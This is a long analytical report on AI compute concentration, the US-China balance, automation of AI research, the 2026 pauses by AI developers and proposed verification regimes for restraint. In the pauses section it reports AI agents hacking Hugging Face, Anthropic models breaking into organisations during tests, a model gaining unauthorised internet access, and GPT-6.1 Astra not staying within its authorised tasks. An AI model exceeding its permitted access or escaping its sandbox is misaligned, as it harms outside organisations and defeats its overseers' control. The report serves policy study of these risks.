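OpenAI now has the most compute, but the estimated ranges overlap so much that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, may have been ahead. Google's advantage from owning compute largely disappears because it rents out much of it and uses some of the rest for search and advertising. The smallest coalition with more compute than OpenAI is Anthropic and SpaceXAI, with 1.81 million. OpenAI and DeepMind together would have a majority of the five developers' compute, but OpenAI and Anthropic would not.

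All five developers are essential in Niou and Ordeshook's sense, so their model predicts that all would survive. The ruling-coalition model of Acemoglu and colleagues predicts otherwise, but its result is very sensitive to the compute estimates. With Epoch's central estimates, DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI would expel the other two. If DeepMind had just 2 per cent more compute, it would outweigh Meta and SpaceXAI combined, so they could not trust it, and the ruling coalition would be DeepMind, Anthropic and SpaceXAI. Epoch's range for DeepMind is far wider than 2 per cent, so the model cannot predict which companies would combine.

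The five developers also used less than half of the world's AI compute. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You put OpenAI's share at 10 to 15 per cent of the chips in operation. Chips take time to install, so he could only estimate that 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold were running.

### The same test by country

The five largest owners of AI compute are all American. If the United States counts as one actor, it holds at least 71 per cent of the total, so even a coalition of every other country, including China, would hold less.

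Counting chips by location gives a similar result. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, which leaves about 18 per cent for everyone else. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* reports that in September 2026 President Macron of France invited countries such as India, Brazil and Canada to pool their computing power and investment. If every country outside the two leaders joined, the group would have more compute than China but only about a quarter as much as the United States. American companies would also own some of the group's compute.

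The American share of new compute is growing. It was between 60 and 63 per cent in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch figures reproduced in Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, *Chart of the Week*.

China's share depends heavily on what one counts:

| What is counted | China's share |
|---|---|
| Compute owned by Chinese companies, end of 2025 | Just over 5% |
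| The same, measured by electrical power | About 11% |
| Compute supplied to China, 2022 to mid-2026 | About 10% |
| Number of chips supplied to China, same period | About 18% |
| Performance of known large clusters, May 2025 | 15% |
| AI computing hubs run by Chinese companies | About 30% |

The last row comes from an Oxford University report summarised by GZERO Media, and the others come from Epoch's data. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* converted the figures to electrical power, which gives China a larger share because its chips do less work per watt. China also has a larger share of chips than of compute because it relies more on weaker chips, as 何 (2026) explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. The count of hubs gives small and huge hubs equal weight.

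The ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, most likely about 660,000. Adding 660,000 would raise China's share from 5 per cent to between 8 and 9 per cent, and adding 1.6 million would raise it to about 13 per cent. Neither of Epoch's estimates includes the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Chinese government may also have clusters that nobody outside knows about, and staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the cluster data for China as a lower bound. But China could match the United States only if outsiders had missed most of its compute.

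The H100-equivalent is a rough unit because it measures how many simple calculations a chip can do per second, but running AI agents also requires a lot of memory and fast links between chips. In mid-2026, Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips supplied half of the world's compute by the usual measure, but about 73 per cent by an Epoch index designed for running agents, according to the Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Owners of the newest chips may therefore be further ahead than the tables suggest.

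### Spending and revenue

Planned spending gives some idea of how the shares will change. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the five American companies will invest about 764 billion dollars in capital projects in 2026, against 102 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. The Chinese companies' spending was growing slightly faster, at over 80 per cent a year against about 76, but at those rates they would need many decades to catch up. Some of this money goes to things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

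Revenue is more evenly divided between the two leading developers. In August 2025, OpenAI's annualized revenue was 13 billion dollars and Anthropic's had recently reached 5 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025). Anthropic's then rose from 9 to 30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Reuters reported in August 2026 that it was above 65 billion at the end of July, and Axios reported in September that OpenAI's was near 70 billion. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and companies may calculate annualized revenue differently. Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

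Both companies use this money to rent more compute. Anthropic spent nearly 10 billion dollars on it in the third quarter of 2026, according to You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI planned to spend about 50 billion over the year, or an average of 12.5 billion a quarter, but its spending has been growing more slowly, tripling each year.

You's newsletter article illustrates how such growth could change companies' shares of AI compute. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20 per cent of the world's AI compute and quadruple their use every year, while the world's total triples. They would have 40 per cent after two and a half years and about 80 per cent after five. At the same growth rates, a single company that started with 12.5 per cent would pass half in just under five years, without a merger.

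*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, but gives reasons to doubt that this pace can last. Investment in AI was already approaching a trillion dollars a year, almost 1 per cent of the world's output, and consumed most of the operating profits of the companies paying for it. Once the leading developers use most of the world's AI compute, their share of it can no longer rise much, so their compute can grow only as fast as chip production.

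### Who could hold up production

The United States has a majority of AI chips but depends on foreign companies to make them. American companies dominate chip design, and Nvidia alone designed the chips that provide more than 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). But almost all leading AI chips come from TSMC's factories, which need ASML's lithography machines to print circuit patterns onto silicon.

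CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) says that chip supply already limits AI growth and that new manufacturing capacity takes years to build. Manufacturers have to expand several kinds of production at once, including memory and the advanced packaging that joins memory to processors. While chips are scarce, Nvidia and TSMC can affect the balance between developers by choosing which customers to serve first.

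China has its own suppliers, but they are well behind. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 per cent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reached a similar figure for 2026, even though it assumed that Huawei would make far more chips than most analysts expected. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC produces many faulty chips, partly because ASML doesn't ship its most advanced machines to China. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites a CNAS estimate that only about 26 per cent of the chips from SMIC's leading process work, against 90 per cent at TSMC. SMIC therefore has to make about three and a half times as many chips as TSMC to get the same number that work.

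China controls other bottlenecks. It has about 90 per cent of the rare earths needed to make chips, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). It also has more room to expand its electricity supply. Heffernan reports that China added over eight times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025, while Morgan Stanley expects American data centres to be about 49 gigawatts short of power by 2028. Heffernan thinks energy will decide the contest. That seems premature while China lacks the chips to use the power, but it could become true if Chinese chip production improves faster than Epoch expects.

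A general breakdown in trade would probably hurt China more than the United States, since Epoch estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply.

### How long anyone stays ahead

Shares of compute measure what developers could do, and test results help show whether a larger share has led to a lasting lead in capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines dozens of tests into a single score for each AI model. OpenAI's GPT-4 ranked first for about a year after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 to mid-2026, the lead changed hands 17 times and the typical leader lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The longest lead in that period, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months.

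These counts treat each model as a separate contender, so a company that overtakes its own leading model adds a change of leader. Using Epoch's data, the organisation Globaia counts 12 times that the lead has passed from one laboratory to another since GPT-4. If that count runs to autumn 2026, a laboratory has typically led for two to three months. Some changes may also be noise, because the scores have margins of error and the top models often score close together.

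So far no developer has been able to get far ahead of the others, but a race this close may tempt the leader to take fewer precautions, as it does in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

Developers outside the leading companies are not far behind either. In May 2026 Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, a gap about as large as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap may be larger in skills that matter for conflict. Heffernan reports that a joint American and British assessment of Kimi K3, an open Chinese model released in July 2026, found it significantly weaker than the newest American models at cyber tasks. Downloading a model also doesn't provide the chips to run millions of copies of it.

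Every model that has led the index since 2023 is American. Chinese models have followed an average of seven months later, with gaps between four and 14 months, according to Epoch AI. Ordinary users may hardly notice the difference. On Arena, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed models, the best American model scored 1,503 in March 2026 and the best Chinese one 1,464. By the usual formula for such ratings, people would prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time.

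China trails the United States by less than its shortage of compute would predict. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, calculated that the United States' roughly sixteenfold advantage in training compute should produce a lead of about 13 months. It estimated the actual lead at about six and a half months and attributed the difference to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. If that is right, distillation has removed about half of the American lead, which supports Davidson's view that a leader needs to block diffusion to outgrow everyone else.

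### Control that ownership figures miss

Renting can transfer the use of compute quickly. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its competitor xAI, now part of SpaceX. That transfer would put Anthropic nearly level with DeepMind in the end-of-2025 estimates and halve SpaceXAI's share. But Anthropic would still depend on a competitor, which might refuse to renew the contract. Ownership probably matters more in a serious conflict, when an owner might break a contract to keep its chips.

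Companies also own parts of one another. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, argues that the largest technology companies are buying growing stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic as a hedge against the failure of their own models. None of these stakes gives control. If Google could direct Anthropic, which gets much of its compute from Google, DeepMind and Anthropic would together have 45 per cent of the five developers' compute, and only the other three combined could outweigh them. As a major supplier to Anthropic and an investor in it, Amazon would have strong reasons to resist such control.

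The American majority also depends on how far the government can direct its companies. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* describes a dispute that began in late 2025 between Anthropic and the Pentagon over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, apparently as a punishment, even though American forces were using its Claude model in operations in Iran. The government could hurt a leading developer but could not simply command it. Segal thinks the Chinese Communist Party is clearly in charge of China's companies, although their interests sometimes differ from the state's. Counting China as one actor is therefore more realistic than counting the United States as one, at least in peacetime, since the American government might claim much wider powers in an emergency.

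Public rankings also miss models that a developer keeps to itself or shares with only a few partners. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own. Selected partners were using it to find and fix bugs before any public release. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. The partners used their access for defence, but an attacker with the same head start could have kept the vulnerabilities secret. A developer that kept its best model private could be well ahead while a rival's model, or an older one of its own, topped the public rankings.

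### How much AI research AI does

A seven-week lead has little strategic value now, but it could matter a great deal if AI came to do most AI research. Anthropic's own reports suggest that this automation is advancing quickly. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said Claude had written over 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

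The amount of code Claude wrote is weak evidence of who had the ideas. Anthropic used its own models to judge how much of the work Claude led, and people still supervised that work. Even if the 26 per cent figure is right, and Claude did that share instantly while the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 35 per cent faster.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an automated research intern, a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that month that more than half of the system's successes on tasks of four to eight hours had needed human help.

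Independent evidence is less dramatic. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Epoch found in September 2026 that the best score on its capabilities index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, with no sustained acceleration, although developers had more compute and more help from AI each year. That fits the rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, who found no self-sustaining feedback yet. But the index covers only models that Epoch can test, so if one company's research began to accelerate, its rivals might not see it in the scores until the company released the results.

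## Attempts to slow AI development so far

Campaigners have asked AI developers to slow down since at least 2023, and in 2026 several developers paused part of their work. These attempts offer some evidence about whether a race can be slowed, but the evidence is strong only if a developer gave up something its rivals could use to get ahead.

### Two public appeals

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, who launched his own AI company, xAI, four months later. No leading developer announced a pause in response, and no government imposed one.

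The pause would probably have hurt OpenAI the most. It had just released GPT-4, so its rivals could have spent the six months catching up without breaking the terms. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that slowing down made little sense then because researchers couldn't have learned much about dangerous behaviour from such weak models. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. That is a reasonable point about technical research, but governments could have used the time to work out how to monitor a pause, which doesn't require advanced models.

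The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. More than 100,000 people signed, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not. The ban would have required them to stop developing the technology they were racing to build, with no date for resuming.

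Polls suggest most Americans favour caution. In a survey of 2,000 adults that the institute published with the statement, 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or at all, and only 5 per cent favoured fast, unregulated development. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development, while 9 per cent put speed first. Support for a pause may be weaker. The research organisation Rethink Priorities estimated in 2023 that 51 per cent of Americans supported one and 25 per cent opposed it. Support might be lower if the question mentioned that China could continue development, and none of these figures measure how many people would change their vote over the issue.

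### A pledge to pause, and its withdrawal

In 2023, Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to stop training more capable models if it did not yet have the safeguards the policy required for them. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

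By Epoch's count, the typical leading model has held first place for about seven weeks, so a company that pauses only when it has a significant lead may almost never pause. The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' race model behaves similarly when everyone's capability is public, taking only as much care as its lead allows. Anthropic could also rewrite the policy without anyone else's consent. Bostrom saw the same weakness in a developer's promise to share its work.

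In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement on the automation of AI research. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to coordinate a slowdown. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

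The employees were not asking anyone to slow down yet, so signing put their companies at no disadvantage. But the letter showed that many of the people building these systems wanted a pause to be possible.

### The pauses of 2026

The first pauses by leading developers came after OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face in July. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* on 18 August that the company was pausing some of its most advanced training and moving resources to safety. Most of the paused work was reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which developers reward a model for completing tasks. The table also draws on OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

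| Developer | What it stopped | For how long | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, announced 18 August | The attack on Hugging Face |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | The attack on Hugging Face |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments and external cybersecurity tests | Several weeks, announced 31 August | Its models had broken into three organisations during tests |
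| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date announced | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks |
| Anthropic | Initial training of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | No particular incident |

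OpenAI used its September pause to look for other ways its systems could escape. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and cut off internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying some of these flaws had let agents reach the live internet. OpenAI itself decided when it was safe to resume. The safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research later said they had found other weaknesses in its internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

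OpenAI said that the September pause came at a "real competitive cost". The company planned to spend about 50 billion dollars on compute in 2026, so leaving all of that compute idle for 11 days would have wasted about 1.5 billion dollars. The actual loss was probably much smaller, because OpenAI could still serve customers with released models. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may have cost more in lost sales. But OpenAI could still study the model and perhaps use it internally, so withholding it from the public did not necessarily slow the company's research.

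Rivals continued to release models during these pauses. The Chinese company DeepSeek released an experimental model on 21 August, a week before OpenAI resumed its largest run. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI's second pause began. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, the day before that pause ended, but restricted access to it at first. OpenAI's pause did not persuade Anthropic or Google to hold back models that were ready. These dates don't show whether rivals trained faster while OpenAI was stopped, because developers do most of the work on a model well before they release it.

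Anthropic's suspension in August overlapped with OpenAI's, but Anthropic had its own incidents to deal with. Each company had a reason to stop regardless of what its rivals did, since a system that breaks into other organisations exposes its developer to lawsuits, investigations and lost customers. Airlines similarly ground aircraft after finding a dangerous fault, even if their competitors keep flying. Nick Reese, a former American homeland security official quoted in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026), suggests that people judge AI companies as they judge airlines, by how long they have gone without a crash.

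### What the developers agreed on

On 12 September Amodei proposed that companies slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI had begun to speed up AI research considerably, and a more capable group of agents that behaved like those in the Hugging Face attack might cause catastrophic damage. He suggested three steps:

1. Developers would give independent evaluators inside their companies much the same access as employees.
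2. Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei hoped researchers would have an extra year or two to make AI safer before it reached critical levels of capability. He stressed that he was not proposing to halt training.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Anthropic committed to the first step, admitting evaluators, without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. This is the clearest case of one company following a rival's lead. But admitting evaluators doesn't require a company to slow down, so neither gave up much of its competitive position.

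Evaluators could still make a later slowdown easier by giving each company better evidence that the others were complying. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic had begun working with some evaluators by November, but the blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given them full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property. At the end of that month, OpenAI was still in much the position of a player in a trust dilemma, saying that it had to make major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards.

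The second step would require companies to give up more. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. Those who publicly supported slowing down also disagreed about what to slow. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That might reduce misuse by customers, but it would do little to slow the race inside the companies. It would also leave the most capable systems with a few people, a condition that Forethought thinks could make a coup easier.

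Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied on 15 September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. ETV Bharat reported that he pointed to Meta's decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns. Companies can make such decisions alone when they find a fault in their own model. An agreement matters more when a company would like to wait longer but expects competitors to overtake it.

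Financial pressures also discourage waiting. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Huamani and Chan report that OpenAI said it would not do so in 2026, while it continued its safety work. Anthropic went ahead in November and raised $81 billion.

### Washington's response

President Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown within days of Amodei's essay. Alberto quotes him in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". If Trump believes that, he has little reason to give up an American lead, even if the companies that hold it ask him to.

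On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Trump prefers this term for AI in general, not only for systems far beyond human ability.) Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to introduce internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no one can enforce it in court. On the same day he vowed never to "stifle" AI.

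The accord does not limit how fast a company can develop AI or how much compute it can use, so a company could comply fully and still race. Outside audits might reveal some dangerous shortcuts if the auditors have enough access, but companies would still have to act on the findings.

Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, notes that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were still no new laws and no real enforcement. On 30 November several companies appealed for rules again. Amodei proposed that regulators be able to block the training or release of dangerous models. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, and said these limits could rise as safeguards and human abilities improved. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's proposal for a global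 pact to keep AI under human control.

NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants to base its proposed limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI said it would publish its own progress on this measure despite the commercial sensitivity. This could help rivals judge whether OpenAI was holding back, but in Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing that a rival is close can also lead a team to take more risks.

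David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competitors. He argued that large developers could afford to comply, while companies with many small, specialised models could not. If assessments and audits cost 20 million dollars a year, for example, they would take 0.04 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns 50 billion, but 40 per cent for one that earns 50 million. Applying the same requirements to both could concentrate AI resources further, even if the rule was meant to slow the race. Lawmakers could avoid much of this by covering only the most capable models, but advocates of AI safety also worry about smaller ones, particularly those that anyone can download and modify.

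### The dialogue between the United States and China

China's leaders had their own objections to Amodei's plan. He wanted the United States to seek an agreement with China while continuing to restrict its access to advanced chips. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also wanted stronger protection against the theft and distillation of American models, so that China could not overtake the United States during a slowdown. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the proposal as an attempt to preserve American dominance and exclude China from AI governance. Soviet leaders had similar reasons to distrust the Baruch Plan.

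Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported on 26 September that the United States and China had agreed to hold an exchange on AI by November. They also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to the official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that work on the dialogue had begun. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release. He said the new channel would let either side promptly warn the other of a serious incident. Such warnings might help in a crisis like the cyberattack in RAND's exercise, if each government believed the other.

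Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In 2024, President Biden and Xi had agreed more narrowly that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. It is unclear whether officials also met separately for the promised exchange on AI.

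None of these steps would slow either country's AI development. A general can approve a decision that AI has largely prepared, and a government can report an accident without stopping the work that caused it. The agreement on military decisions is easy to keep while commanders still want to make those decisions themselves, and outsiders would struggle to check whether a human had really been involved.

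Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reports that at the Asia-Pacific summit in the same city, Trump opposed any global regulation that might control or restrain AI, although he accepted that AI carried some dangers. Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China has less compute than the United States and would probably lose less from a joint slowdown, so Xi's support for coordination is not strong evidence that he would accept a slowdown if China were ahead.

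The rivalry over chips continued throughout. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the United States had tightened its chip export controls days before the summit and that China had threatened countermeasures. The two leaders promised more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account, but announced no major breakthrough. The same newspaper's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that they expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

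### Anthropic delays its next model

The strongest case of voluntary restraint so far may be Anthropic's delay of its next model, announced on 30 November. The company moved the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, from November to January. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei said that the company wanted to meet a higher standard of safety and that no specific incident had prompted the delay.

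Pressure from staff may have contributed. Shortly before, Axios had reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI thought their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones.

Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety and security projects. The company said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It also postponed the general release of some advanced models. But Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that smaller research projects continued, and that Anthropic had announced two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. Anthropic's customers may therefore notice little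 difference for months.

Amodei called six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. METR estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, six weeks brings about as much progress as twelve weeks did in 2025. If AI keeps accelerating research, a delay of a given length will mean giving up more progress, and companies may be less willing to accept one.

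Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, so investors did not seem alarmed. Other news may have moved the price, but some investors may have thought that a safer company would keep its customers or that rivals would gain little in six weeks. If restraint can raise a company's value, it is easier to sustain than the race models assume. A delay that investors expected to make Anthropic lose its position would test this better.

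The company is also trying out a rule meant to slow AI's contribution to its own development. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, describes a 14-day wait before a new model may help improve future models. Amodei wants the law to begin with a wait of 60 to 90 days. Suppose each model helps build the next, and a generation takes 120 days:

| Time to build a generation | Added by a 14-day wait | Added by a 90-day wait |
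|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 12% | 75% |
| 30 days | 47% | 300% |

A fixed wait between model generations has more effect as research becomes faster. With a 60-day wait, a company could complete at most about six generations a year, however quickly its AI systems worked. The limit would be weaker if a developer could keep improving an existing model without it counting as a new one.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. thezvi asks him whether he would favour a pause that every relevant party joined. Only his first reason depends on what rivals do. If the other two are enough for him to oppose a pause, better checks on China or OpenAI would not change his mind.

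One company's delay may also achieve little if the others continue. Fudan University summarises a report that makes this argument, and concludes that leading laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, with effective checks. OpenAI published its proposal for shared limits on the day Anthropic announced its delay, but did not present the proposal as a matching delay.

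Amodei has promised to extend the delay if he is not satisfied with the company's progress on safety by January. That promise would be harder to keep if a rival had clearly moved ahead by then. The pauses so far have lasted between 11 days and several weeks, and the developers that paused could expect to remain among the leaders. OpenAI and Anthropic have interrupted valuable work, usually after something went wrong, but no leading developer has yet given a rival a lasting advantage by pausing.

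## Ways to enforce restraint: what feasibility studies find

OpenAI and Anthropic could end their pauses whenever they liked, and neither could check what its rivals were doing in the meantime. Researchers have proposed several ways to enforce restraint among companies or states that don't trust each other.

| Design | Who must take part | What it limits | How others detect cheating | What follows | Who gains power |
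|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified treaty | The United States and China, then nearly everyone | Large training runs and some research | Chip counts, inspections, informants; slow if a site is hidden | Sanctions, then sabotage | The states that run the treaty |
| Threat of sabotage | Nobody has to sign | Attempts to build superintelligence | Spying, which must succeed before the project does | Sabotage, possibly bombing | States that can sabotage others |
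| Allied lead | The United States and allies that make chips | Rivals' compute | Tracking of chips, often after smugglers have moved them | Penalties and tighter controls | The allies, above all the United States |
| Restraint by the leader | The leading state | How it uses AI against other states | Open laws and inspections; secret weapons may go unnoticed | Loss of reputation or of assets held abroad | The leader |
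| Coalition of middle powers | The countries that supply the chip industry | Everyone's new chips | Sales and shipping records | The members stop supplying | The suppliers |
| Jointly owned AI | Its owners | Separate projects | Members see inside the project, but not inside secret ones | Loss of access | The owners, in shares that may change |

### A treaty with inspections

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues offer a full draft treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), took some of its principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

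The newer draft treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence until people learn how to build it safely, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused too, it might take a couple of years for someone else to catch up. The treaty therefore starts with the United States and China and aims to bring in nearly every other state.

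The proposal would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 calculations, and would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 calculations, which is above the limit. People could keep using existing models, but the training run that Anthropic has put off until January would almost certainly be illegal.

The coalition would check compliance in five steps:

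1. It counts new chips at the few factories that can make them and follows them to their owners.
2. It looks for chips already sold, using sales records, mandatory declarations, data on electricity use, intelligence, surprise inspections and whistleblowers.
3. Owners move their chips into monitored facilities. Anyone may keep up to 16 H100-equivalents elsewhere, which cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025.
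4. Inspectors establish whether the chips in each facility are running existing models or training new ones. At first they would need constant physical access.
5. For approved training runs, inspectors also check that developers use only permitted methods.

The fourth and fifth steps could expose military and commercial secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check computations without revealing them. While a data centre works, its hardware produces cryptographic commitments, which are short strings that identify data without disclosing it. Later, the owner brings the data to a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard together. Computers there confirm that the data matches the strings, run the inspectors' secret tests on it and release only the results. An owner who trained a forbidden model could not substitute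 harmless data afterwards, because it would not match the strings.

Some of Nvidia's newest chips already support confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on private data and see only the answer. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) reports that the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated such an exchange. Harack thinks regulators could use the method widely today for commercial models, but he would not rely on it against a determined attack by the United States or China.

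A stronger version might record all traffic on a data centre's network. Harack and colleagues think companies could design and build the recording devices within months, because the devices don't have to be made in the most advanced factories. But nobody knows how difficult or expensive it would be to install them everywhere. Adding new monitoring functions to AI chips would take years. Each side would also have to trust that the chips had no hidden functions, because examining the whole structure of an advanced chip destroys it.

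Their overall ratings show how much depends on the kind of agreement:

| Agreement | Could states verify it today? | After five years of serious work? |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
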